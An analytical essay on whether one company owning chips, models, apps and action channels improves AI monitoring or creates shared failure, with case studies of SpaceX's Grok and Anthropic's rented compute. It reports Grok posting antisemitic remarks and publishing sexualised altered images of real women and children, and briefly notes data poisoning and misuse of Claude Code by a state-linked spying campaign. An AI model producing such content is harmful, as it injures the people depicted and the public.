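# One company owning the chips, models, products and action channels of AI: better monitoring or shared failure

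## What it means for one company to own the chips, the model, the product and the means to act

A chatbot or coding assistant depends on several layers of technology, which the industry calls the AI stack. The bottom layer is compute, which consists of specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The next layer is the model, a large neural network that turns an input into an output. The third is the application, the product a person opens, such as a chat window or a code editor. The top layer consists of action channels, the routes by which an AI system changes something outside its own text, such as a code repository, a cloud account, a browser or a social network.

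Vertical integration means that one firm owns successive layers, such as the chips and the model, instead of buying them from other companies. Several of the largest AI companies moved in that direction in 2025 and 2026. Such a firm has more records to check for faults or misuse, but fewer outsiders who could notice what it missed or refuse to cooperate.

### One request, four layers

Suppose a programmer tells a code editor that their employer's invoices show the wrong date. The editor gathers the files that look relevant and sends them, with the request, to a model running on chips in a data centre. The model replies with a command in a fixed format, such as one to open the file that handles dates. The editor carries out the command and returns the result, and the model issues the next command. It may change a line, run the tests and change the line again. An AI agent is a model that runs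 in such a loop with tools, taking many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. When the agent finishes, it uses the programmer's credentials to write the corrected file to the employer's repository, and the change may reach customers the same day.

Each layer produces its own records. The data centre's operator knows which account used how much computing power, but usually little about the task. The model provider has the inputs and outputs. The editor's maker has the list of commands and knows which ones the programmer approved, while the repository's host has the change itself and everything else the account did that day. If four firms run the four layers, none of them has all the records. A single owner could match the records by time and account. It could also stop the chips, withdraw the model, block the command or revoke the credentials, and anyone who stole the right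 administrator's password could do the same.

### Owning, renting and holding a stake

A company that owns a layer can order the people who run it to stop it or hand over its logs. A customer can do only what the contract allows, and the supplier keeps its own staff and records and some freedom to refuse. A minority shareholder usually cannot give orders.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, secures large amounts of computing capacity through leases and contracts rather than ownership. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, through which the company plans to set up its own data centres. But partners will secure the buildings and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the capacity for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute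 goes to R&D* (2026) shows that the company's contracts with cloud providers vary considerably in how binding they are. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion up to July 2033 whether or not it uses the chips, and can leave only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Either side can leave the SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. The Google contract commits Anthropic almost as firmly as ownership would, but doesn't give it an owner's authority over Google's engineers.

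Owning a stake in another company is an even looser tie. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, took about 11 per cent of the French developer Mistral AI in 2025 and a seat on a strategy committee, where ASML's role is advisory. A stake still gives the investor a reason to want the other firm to grow, which bears on whether the investor would ever refuse to supply it.

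Horizontal integration joins firms in the same layer, as when two model developers merge. It reduces the number of competitors, whereas vertical integration reduces the number of independent suppliers and customers along the chain.

### Who holds what at the end of 2026

Shivam (2026), in *AI in 2026*, surveyed in early December how the large technology companies had expanded beyond their old businesses. Lin (2026), in *AI 軍備競賽重心轉移*, a Taiwanese summary of wire reports, had made a rougher inventory of the layers in July. With the contracts above, they give roughly this picture:

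| Company | Compute | Model | Application | Action channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns data centres; designs TPU chips | Gemini | Search, Gemini app, Workspace | Owns Android, Workspace and Google Cloud accounts |
| SpaceX | Owns data centres; buys Nvidia chips | Grok | Grok, the code editor Cursor | Owns X; Cursor reaches customers' repositories |
| OpenAI | Rents, chiefly from cloud firms; is developing a chip with Broadcom | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex | Mostly accounts at other firms; own device in preparation |
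| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX; leases further sites | Claude | Claude apps | Mostly accounts at other firms |
| Meta | Owns data centres; is developing chips; also rents from Google | Muse | Meta AI | Owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp; sells smart glasses |
| Amazon | Owns data centres; designs Trainium chips; buys Nvidia chips | Nova, Ergo | Bedrock, Alexa | Owns AWS cloud accounts and its shop |
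| Microsoft | Owns data centres; designs Maia chips | MAI; also uses OpenAI's models | Copilot | Owns Windows, Office and GitHub |
| Nvidia | Designs the chips that most of the others buy | Nemotron | Agent software for businesses; has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models | Few of its own |

Google comes closest to owning the whole chain. Lin called it the only company with a position in every layer, though it designs its chips and relies on contract manufacturers to make them. SpaceX owns the layers from the data centre to the social network but uses Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are strong in the middle of the chain and depend on other companies at both ends. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

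The recorded motives for integration are commercial. A newsletter from Mint, an Indian business daily, argued in July 2026 that technology firms integrate while the interfaces between layers are unsettled and split up once those interfaces become standard. A model's design still affects which chip suits it, and nobody has settled how an agent should work across other companies' software. Companies also want bargaining power. Semafor's *Amazon takes a jab at Nvidia over chips shift* (2026) describes each company taking as much control of each layer as it can, with Amazon promoting its own chips while it still relies on Nvidia's. Tom Braithwaite, a Financial Times columnist, recalled in November 2026 that IBM dominated mainframes as an integrated company, then built its personal computer on Intel's chips and Microsoft's software, which let nimbler rivals take the market. The present wave of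 integration may therefore pass. And if companies buy layers to save money or secure supply, better monitoring is a by-product that they are free to neglect.

### The case for a single owner

Monitoring, in this context, is the collecting and checking of records of what a system and its users do, in order to detect misuse or misbehaviour. The argument that integration improves it, and improves what follows from it, rests on three premises:

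- Misuse and misbehaviour leave traces in several layers, and a firm with all the records can find a pattern that none of four separate suppliers would find in its own.
- A firm that commands every layer can correct a fault faster, because it needs nobody's consent to retrain the model, block a tool or close an account.
- A firm that built and runs everything cannot pass the blame to a supplier or a customer.

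If they hold, an integrated company will find faults sooner, repair them sooner and have more reason to prevent them.

There is good evidence that long supply chains scatter responsibility. Cen and colleagues summarise 2023 work by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, who used the term "accountability horizon" to describe how little a firm in a supply chain can see beyond its direct contractual partners. The same year, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus drew on interviews with engineers, who tended to accept responsibility only for the components they controlled. These findings are weaker evidence that a single owner would concentrate responsibility again, since engineers inside a very large company also work on components. Integration provides one party that must explain a harm, but accountability also requires an outsider who can check the explanation and impose consequences,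 and integration does not provide one.

Owning every layer may not let a company act quickly. Zimubang's *全栈AI，其实是个陷阱？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that asks whether owning the full stack is a trap, argues that integration removes dependence on outsiders but leaves the company with the work of coordinating its own businesses. It says that Google had so many businesses that coordination became unusually hard and delayed its flagship model. An emergency shutdown needs less coordination than a product launch, so I would not apply the lesson in full, but the example does show that, even under one owner, the person who sees a problem may not be able to quickly reach the person who can fix it.

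Records from the chips, model, product and action channels help a company monitor its AI only if it keeps them, may lawfully combine them and assigns someone to read them.

### The case against

A company that runs all four layers tends to have one login system, one tool for releasing software, one security team and one chief executive for all of them. A single fault in any of these can be a common cause, meaning that it makes several parts or safeguards fail at once. Two checks that each miss one fault in a hundred will together miss only one in ten thousand if their failures are unrelated, but far more if both depend on the same component. A decision can also be a common cause. If management decides that a launch cannot wait, the people who run the chips, the model and the product all have to follow that decision.

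Integration can also widen the blast radius, meaning everything a single fault or misused permission can damage. The agent that corrected the invoices had one programmer's access to one repository. A similar agent inside an integrated firm might have access to the software that runs the data centres, or to the system that records what agents do, and a mistake could then erase the evidence that it happened.

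Outsiders have to rely on an integrated company's own account of an incident, because the witnesses are its employees. A separate cloud provider or repository host would have its own logs and, sometimes, its own reasons to report the incident. An integrated company also has fewer veto points, which are separate parties, such as a chip supplier, a cloud provider or an app store, whose refusal can stop or slow a product.

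Much of this disagreement is about two kinds of access. Combining records requires permission to read across the layers, while permission to change things across them lets a single fault or breach do widespread damage. An owner could let its security staff read everything and let almost no one make changes across layers. Separate ownership does not rule out shared failure either, because four independent firms that rent from the same cloud may all be exposed to the same fault without knowing it. Engineering can therefore address much of the worry about shared faults, but it cannot create an outsider with the power to refuse.

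### Would a supplier refuse?

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an undated essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, bases a theory of market structure on that power. It argues that slowing AI is easiest if companies are horizontally integrated but not vertically integrated. A developer without close rivals has no one to race, and separate suppliers can restrain it.

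The essay imagines a sector of five companies, each the only one in its layer. One makes GPUs, the graphics chips that run much of AI, and another writes operating systems. A third collects training data, a fourth trains base models, and a fifth fine-tunes them, or trains them further for particular uses. If any of the five grew alarmed, it could delay the others, who would have no competitor to turn to. It probably could not stop development, because there are several ways to make progress. If the five merged, there would still be no race between competitors, but everything would depend on the caution of one management. The essay adds that antitrust law pushes in the opposite direction, since it typically accepts vertical mergers and treats horizontal ones as the problem.

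This argument depends on the unstated assumption that some supplier would refuse. If, for illustration, each of the five has a one-in-ten chance of refusing a dangerous project and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single owner. If all five base their decisions on the same sales forecast, they will mostly accept or refuse together, and the advantage of having separate suppliers shrinks towards zero.

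Today's suppliers have strong reasons not to refuse Anthropic computing power on safety grounds. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, have invested in it, buy its products and compete with it. If they refused, they would lose a customer and lower the value of their own stakes in the company. Anthropic's prospectus instead names the commercial danger that its suppliers might keep scarce capacity for themselves.

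The largest buyers can also replace any single supplier. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* reports that Anthropic can direct work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, although the analyst Patrick Moorhead cautions that switching remains difficult, especially for training. A supplier's refusal would therefore delay the developer and raise its costs, which is all AI Impacts claims. But a chip supplier knows little about what a model does, so it would often have to refuse on suspicion.

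Horizontal concentration, where one company dominates the market for models, has its own dangers. Vipra and Korinek (2023) analysed them in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, when GPT-4 was the leading model. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, because training is expensive and each further use costs very little. They wrote that competition could push developers to neglect safety research and release models too early, so a responsible monopolist might be preferable to a breakneck race, and that a small number of developers would be easier to monitor. But they also warned that a monopolist could use its profits to pay for faster progress towards dangerous capabilities, and could influence regulators.

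Vipra and Korinek also described what happens when firms across the economy build on one model. Every product inherits the model's errors, and an attacker who tampers with its training data can affect all of them, as can a provider that withdraws access. Horizontal concentration creates this common cause of failure even without vertical integration. The five-company sector would be fully exposed to it, because any of the five companies could object but all would depend on the same base model. They recommended keeping the market open to new entrants while regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, paying particular attention to their expansion into neighbouring layers. Their account of who led the market is out of date, but the trade-off they described still applies.

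### A map of the dependencies

How concentrated the real chain is and where a failure would spread are partly empirical questions, which Cen and colleagues tried to answer with public documents. They started with 36 model providers and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, investments, acquisitions and similar deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted each pair of organisations and classified the tie between them. After filtering, they obtained a network of 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties from more than 13,000 documents. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and found 45 correct in every field and one with the wrong status. They could not check the other four because the source was no longer available.

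The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80 per cent of the ties between companies. To compare layers, the researchers used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share. One divided by the index gives the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same concentration. The compute and hardware layer has 740 companies but is as concentrated as if it had about 18 of equal size. The model layer has 1,204 companies, equivalent to about 28 of equal size, and the data layer has 559, equivalent to about 38.

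Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but not all of their measures support this. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and the share of the top tenth have both trended upwards. However, the number of equivalent equal companies has also risen, which by their definition indicates a more even spread. Most likely, many small firms have joined at the margins while the leading group has also grown.

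To find chokepoints, they sorted the network into clusters of actors that deal mostly with one another and counted each actor's partners outside its own cluster. Google had 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and Nvidia 443. Within compute, Nvidia had 165 and AMD, in second place, had 48. Most of the organisations that bridge the clusters are in the table above. A fault at one of them could therefore spread widely, even where the law treats its customers as independent.

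These figures count reported ties, but they don't measure how much one company depends on another. A minor partnership announced in a press release counts as much as a contract a company could not operate without. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and many others, ranks only eighth among the bridges in compute, and ASML, whose machines TSMC needs, is not in the top ten. The searches were in English and started from model developers, and private deals are missing. Cen and colleagues suspect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

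The analysis is also hard to apply to vertical integration. It merges Google, its parent Alphabet and its laboratory DeepMind into one actor, so the network omits what Google's chip, model and product divisions supply to one another. It treats X and xAI, the developer of Grok, as two actors, although xAI bought X in March 2025, so it still counts their dealings as ties between companies. A map built from public deals can record less of a firm's internal dependence as the firm integrates more completely.

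## SpaceX: data centres, Grok, X and Cursor under one owner

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, bought the social network X on 28 March 2025. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and finished buying Cursor, a code editor with AI agents built in, that August. Grok has failed conspicuously on X at least twice since the first merger, so there are events against which to check the arguments for a single owner.

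Much of what outsiders know about the combined company comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 1 June before selling shares to the public. US securities law requires such a company to tell investors what could go wrong. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, described the disclosures about xAI in the first version of the filing as among the most comprehensive inventories of regulatory risk from a large generative AI platform. Lawyers write these disclosures to protect the company from later lawsuits, so they may list risks that have never materialised and mention actual events only briefly.

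### What SpaceX joined together

Elon Musk controlled all three companies before they merged, so SpaceX restated its past accounts as though they had been one business. The mergers put the companies' money, staff and data inside one legal entity.

SpaceX acquired Cursor by buying an outside company, Anysphere. In April 2026 it agreed to supply Anysphere with computing capacity and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. Declining to buy would have cost SpaceX $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred service fees. SpaceX exercised the option in June, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, and International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* dates the completion to 14 August.

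SpaceX told investors that it wanted Cursor for its customers and for its records of what programmers ask for, how they revise the results and how they design their software. It expects these records to improve Grok. A security team would want much the same records to find an agent that had misbehaved in a customer's repository, but SpaceX gives training as its reason for collecting them.

SpaceX does not make its own chips. It buys graphics processors through individual purchase orders, with no long-term contract, and rents some computing power from cloud companies under commitments it cannot cancel. It hopes to make chips through Terafab, a project with Intel and Musk's car company Tesla. SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework, and neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in the project. A chip supplier could therefore still choose to slow SpaceX down.

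### Speed, cost and data

SpaceX says that owning the computing power and the rest of the stack lets it train and revise its models faster and at lower cost, and that this "eliminates external bottlenecks". A company in a hurry has little reason to distinguish bottlenecks that only cause delay from those that let outsiders veto its decisions, which critics of integration want to keep.

SpaceX's best evidence is its speed of construction. The first cluster of Colossus, its flagship data centre in Memphis, went into service after 122 days, and the first cluster of Colossus II after 91. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site, though the first Colossus cluster was built in the shell of an existing factory. How SpaceX achieved some of this speed is also in dispute. Various parties have sued or threatened to sue, alleging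 that the company ran gas turbines without the required permits in Southaven, Mississippi, where part of Colossus II stands. SpaceX says it has obtained the permits but warns that a court could still stop it from using power sources the data centres need.

The other advantage is data from X. Grok can draw on about 350 million posts a day, which SpaceX says makes its answers fresher and better grounded. In March 2026 about 550 million people a month used X or Grok, and 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. Because Grok can draw on X posts, anyone with an X account can put text in front of the model.

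In its summary for investors, SpaceX doesn't list better detection of misuse among the advantages of integration. It may still be a real benefit, since a company can do useful things that it doesn't advertise to shareholders. But the prospectus gives some reason for doubt. SpaceX says it has had to give its AI business a new management team and the controls and procedures a larger organisation needs. By its own account, many of these steps were still unfinished four months after the merger.

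SpaceX was also planning more action channels. X is to offer payments through a service called Money. SpaceX and Tesla are developing Macrohard, a platform of agents that would operate computers as office workers do. Both would create useful new records but would also let a fault in Grok cause wider damage.

### Who could overrule Musk

SpaceX's two main classes of shares are Class A, with one vote per share, and Class B, with ten. After the conversions planned for the offering, SpaceX would have had about 6.8 billion Class A and 5.7 billion Class B shares at the end of March 2026. Before the sale of new shares, Class B would therefore have made up 45 per cent of the shares but held 89 per cent of the votes. The June version of the prospectus leaves Musk's exact percentage blank, but SpaceX states that he will hold most of the Class B shares and a majority of all votes.

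Class B holders also elect 51 per cent of the board on their own, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Because one person holds most of the votes, Nasdaq's rules exempt SpaceX from having a majority of independent directors. It must still have a fully independent audit committee, whose usual job is to oversee the accounts.

Small shareholders have few ways to get around this. A shareholder or group needs 3 per cent of the shares to sue directors on the company's behalf. They can put a proposal to a vote only if they have held 3 per cent of the voting shares for six months and canvass the holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power. SpaceX acknowledges that these rules may make proposals impracticable even on matters shareholders consider important.

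For AI safety, this makes Musk's judgement a possible common cause of failure in every layer. Nobody inside the company could refuse him, whether he wanted to keep a Grok feature or remove it. This is part of why the two failures on X went differently.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" in some posts. The account replies publicly when a user tags it, and the model receives the user's post as part of its input.

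xAI published an explanation on X four days later. Late on 7 July it had updated code that sits upstream of the account and helps to assemble the model's instructions. The update brought back some discarded instructions, including one to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post. When a user wrote something extremist, the model tended to answer in kind, and the answer went straight onto the network. xAI said that the underlying model was not at fault, that the update had been active for 16 hours and that it had since removed the old code. It also apologised.

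Users were circulating screenshots while the posts were still appearing. By its own account, xAI saw the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched off the tagging function that afternoon. It did not say that an automatic alarm had alerted it, although it held the code change, the model's instructions and the published posts. If the case for integration is right, a company with all three should connect them quickly, but xAI connected them after the harm was public.

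Switching the account off required nobody else's consent, which favours single ownership. But a developer can also withdraw a bot from a network it doesn't own. In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, now X, and users soon had it repeating racist abuse. Microsoft, which didn't own Twitter, also withdrew its bot after about 16 hours. Two cases nine years apart prove little, but they suggest that the speed of correction depended more on the developer's attention than on who owned the network.

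A separately owned X would have been a second party with its own rules about abusive accounts and no stake in Grok's success. It might have suspended the account earlier, or it might have done nothing. In the merged company, X's moderators had the same employer as the people who ran Grok, and would have had to act against that employer's flagship product.

Integration also helped the fault spread. The model took in posts from X, imitated them and published the results there. SpaceX acknowledges that critics have alleged that Grok is susceptible to "data poisoning", which is deliberate tampering with the material a model learns from. The July fault lay in the instructions instead, but it also depended on the connection to X, which SpaceX presents as Grok's main competitive advantage.

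### The images of January 2026

In late December 2025, users began tagging Grok under photographs of women and asking it to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok's account posted the altered pictures as public replies. Some of the pictures sexualised children. The women in the photographs were among the first to object.

This failure happened because the image tool's safeguards allowed requests that they should have blocked, not because of a stray update. Musk responded on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using the account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

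The company therefore took more than two weeks to correct the problem, compared with 16 hours in July, although it had the same controls in both cases. Management had no reason to keep the July posts, but the image tool was a product, and permissiveness was part of its appeal. Even in June 2026, SpaceX was describing a "Spicy" mode for its image generator and an "Unhinged" mode for Grok's voice as features that give users more flexibility and control, while warning in the same passage that they raise the risk of nonconsensual or exploitative imagery. The company knew about the danger and had the power to remove it, but it also had a commercial reason to wait, and X had no separate owner who might have weighed the harm differently.

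The episode also weakens the premise that an integrated company cannot shift the blame. SpaceX had built the model and owned the network, so it had no supplier to accuse, but it could still point to its users. Its prospectus refers to the "misuse" of its products and to allegations that people used them to create such images. It adds that "we may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its technology. That is plausible when the third party is a business that builds Grok into its own software. It is much less plausible for X, where the request, the image and the user's account were all on SpaceX's own systems.

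Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which SpaceX says it relies on, may also give the company some protection. It shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The law dates from 1996, when platforms hosted other people's words, and it is unclear how far it covers a picture made by the platform's own model. If a court refused to extend the protection to such pictures, it would be enforcing the accountability that advocates of integration assume already exists.

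### What outsiders could still do

Governments acted while the image tool was still producing the pictures. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, and both restored access within weeks after receiving assurances. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. X restricted the tool more widely two days later. The timing suggests that government pressure hastened the change, though the company was also facing public anger and may already have been preparing it.

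SpaceX confirms that it has lost access to some markets in the past, but doesn't name them. It also reports investigations by regulators and law enforcement in the United States and abroad into the alleged use of its products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised content representing children. In February the Irish Data Protection Commission, which oversees the AI business's handling of personal data in Europe, opened a large-scale inquiry into whether the business had complied with EU data protection law. The inquiry covers the personal data of Europeans, including children, that Grok's generative functions process within X. SpaceX reported no outcome in June. Common ownership may make the commission's work easier, because it can question one company about both the model and the network. If they belonged to separate firms, the commission would first have to establish which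 firm was responsible for what.

The US Federal Trade Commission had asked SpaceX's AI business and other large technology companies how they judged the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. That inquiry concerns the whole industry and is not a response to the images.

Courts are slower. SpaceX reports continuing lawsuits over the images, including proposed class actions, in which a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Its account of the risks gives no outcomes for them. A damages award can compensate people and discourage further failures, but it comes long after the pictures have spread.

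A court can also act against several businesses at once. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, because of alleged violations of Brazilian law by X. SpaceX did not yet own X, and their only link was Musk. SpaceX cites the episode as an example of the risk from "unstable, malicious or arbitrary" authorities and calls the violations "purported". X complied with the court's orders that autumn and resumed service in Brazil. Starlink customers, who had nothing to do with the dispute, could have lost their service, and SpaceX notes that after such a freeze it may have to keep serving customers without payment.

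The Brazilian order suggests that integration may both increase and limit a government's power over a company. A company with more businesses has more for a determined government to seize, so the government may gain power over it as it grows. But a moderation dispute can then affect people's internet connections, which might make a careful judge hesitate.

The American government is in a similar position. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, which should give them considerable influence, but they also depend on the company. That year, SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches and all five US crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. Officials who wanted to punish SpaceX over Grok would have to consider who else could launch their satellites.

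App stores have a narrower power that they could use within hours. SpaceX has to comply with Apple's and Google's developer rules, including rules on content, and either company could suspend or remove its apps. SpaceX says this might happen and would seriously limit the apps' distribution. X's website would keep running. Google would also be removing a competitor to its own Gemini app, so even a justified decision would look self-interested.

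Advertisers have no long-term commitments to X and can reduce their spending at any time. That would have been a serious threat to X as an independent company, but it matters less inside SpaceX. SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion, while the division that runs Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Investors and lenders were prepared to finance the difference. Advertisers who leave X can still embarrass SpaceX, but they are unlikely to cut off Grok's funding.

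### Anthropic as a tenant

A competitor soon became a much larger source of income for the AI division than advertising. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in Colossus and Colossus II, including about 325,000 Nvidia processors. SpaceX says the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into service. After the first three months, either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

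The companies then expanded the deal. Hindustan Times, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reported in October that the payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. That is about $37 billion a year, roughly twice SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. The original price was $15 billion a year, already more than four times what SpaceX's AI division earned in 2025.

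On paper, SpaceX is now a veto point for Anthropic, because it could give 90 days' notice and take the processors back. It tells investors that the structure of the deal lets it reallocate capacity to its own projects if it needs to. But that would mean giving up an enormous income, and 90 days is far too long for an emergency. Giving notice would be more useful in a commercial dispute, or if SpaceX wanted the chips for Grok. SpaceX says it has enough capacity for both Anthropic and Grok, including Grok-5, which it was training at Colossus II in June.

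The contract also does not make SpaceX responsible for monitoring Claude. SpaceX states that the customer keeps ownership of its content, models and data. Anthropic would be unlikely to rent from a competitor on other terms, and these terms protect its users from a data centre owner with a rival product. But they also mean that SpaceX has records of all four layers only for its own AI, while for Claude it has only what any data centre operator would have.

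The lease makes two competing companies depend on the same data centres. A power failure in Memphis, or a court order against the turbines in Southaven, could interrupt both Grok and Claude. Anthropic could move some of the work to its other suppliers. But a business that used Claude as a backup for Grok, reasonably assuming that rival developers fail separately, might still find both slow on the same day.

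### OpenAI withdraws from Cursor

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the editor and proposed 12 November 2026 as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted so that programmers could keep the existing models for as long as possible, but it would not supply Cursor with any future models.

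OpenAI gave distrust of the new owner as its reason. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over. It also cited Musk's admission under oath, earlier in 2026, that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own. In this technique, called distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. OpenAI's terms forbid it, and OpenAI says xAI has similar terms. OpenAI also said that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its next one, Astra.

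Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, International Business Times reported. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, was more conciliatory and said the two companies were talking about a solution. He said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of Cursor users' traffic.

OpenAI's decision is an example of a supplier refusing an integrated company, which the previous section gave reasons to expect would be rare. The circumstances were unusual because OpenAI sells Codex, a coding product that competes with Cursor, and had just been through a trial against Musk. He had sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company and lost in May, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. The refusal did OpenAI little harm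 and hurt a competitor, so it is weak evidence that a supplier would turn away a profitable customer because that customer's AI was dangerous.

It was also easy to get round. International Business Times noted that programmers could still reach OpenAI's models from inside Cursor with their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. A programmer with a personal account deals with OpenAI directly, and OpenAI can close the account if it finds abuse. But the prompts and answers still pass through an editor that SpaceX owns, so the arrangement only partly addresses the concern about distillation.

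Other developers meanwhile strengthened their ties with Cursor. Engadget reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in the editor. The Free Press Journal expected Cursor to rely more on Grok and the Colossus data centres. Anthropic now rents processors from SpaceX, supplies models to its editor and competes with its model. If Anthropic found that Cursor was misusing Claude, it would have to consider how a dispute might affect its access to those processors.

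## Anthropic: watching and switching off a model that runs on other firms' clouds

Anthropic owns much less of the AI stack than SpaceX does. It trains Claude and makes applications such as Claude Code, but it rents most of its computing power. Three of the companies it rents from, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Claude. A business can buy access through its existing account with one of them, and the cloud company bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, such sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

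This arrangement divides the records of what Claude does among several companies. If the case for a single owner is right, Anthropic should find misuse later and take longer to stop a model than an integrated competitor would. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic had occasion to find misuse and to stop a model.

### What each layer records

The operator of a data centre can measure how much electricity each group of chips draws, how busy the chips are, and how much data passes between them and out to the internet. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while answering customers produces a load that rises and falls with the working day, so an operator can often tell the two apart without reading the data. A very large outward transfer might mean that someone is copying the model's parameters, the numbers a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. But electricity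 readings can't distinguish a request to fix an invoice program from a request to break into a bank.

Before an answer is sent, the company that runs the model can check the prompt and output with classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise forbidden requests. The company can usually tell from the text what the user wants, or at least claims to want. But an intruder who pretends to be testing his own employer's defences writes much the same prompts as an honest tester.

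The application's maker holds the identity and session data, including which account signed in, from what address, how the customer paid and how long the session lasted. A login from an unfamiliar country may mean that someone is using a stolen password, and two accounts that share a payment card probably belong to one person.

The useful records in the action channel are tool calls, which are the model's commands to the surrounding software, and the effects of those calls. The model's operator receives each call and the result the software returns, but not any effects missing from that result. If a command deletes a backup and returns only "done", the backup's owner has better evidence of the deletion.

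How much Anthropic can see depends on how the customer buys Claude. When a programmer signs in to Claude Code with an Anthropic account, Anthropic has the text, the session and the tool calls. When a bank connects its own software to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Amazon has the billing account and only the bank knows which employee typed the request.

For some kinds of misuse, the company that runs the model gets the earliest warning. In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) that it had found among its users. Social networks can detect such a campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic, quoted by the American radio station WDBO, said "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built." A company that owns both a model and a social network, as SpaceX does, could match the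 drafts with the posts itself, whereas Anthropic needs the network's help.

### An invented example: four accounts and twenty requests

In this invented example, one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and one attacker splits a break-in into 20 requests. He sends five from each of four accounts, two bought directly from Anthropic and two through a cloud company. Each request is weak evidence, because an attacker is only twice as likely as an honest customer to send it. An investigator starts with odds of about 1 to 10,000 that a customer is an attacker, and doubles them for each request she can connect to the same person.

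| Records she can combine | Requests | Odds that the sender is an attacker | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 1 | 2 to 10,000 | 0.02% |
| One account | 5 | 32 to 10,000 | 0.3% |
| Both accounts in one channel | 10 | 1,024 to 10,000 | 9% |
| All four accounts | 20 | 1,048,576 to 10,000 | 99% |

If she had records from only one channel, she would have to disturb about ten innocent customers for every attacker she caught, but with records from both she could be nearly certain that a customer she singled out was an attacker.

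The calculation overstates the evidence because it treats each request as independent, and an honest security tester also sends long runs of odd requests. Continuing to double across the four accounts is justified only after establishing that they belong to one person, which takes identity records or distinctive text that appears in all four.

For all of this she needs records from every channel, which she can get by contract without owning a data centre. But if the company deletes each exchange as soon as the model has answered, she can't get beyond the first row.

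### The spying campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. That November it published an account attributing the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

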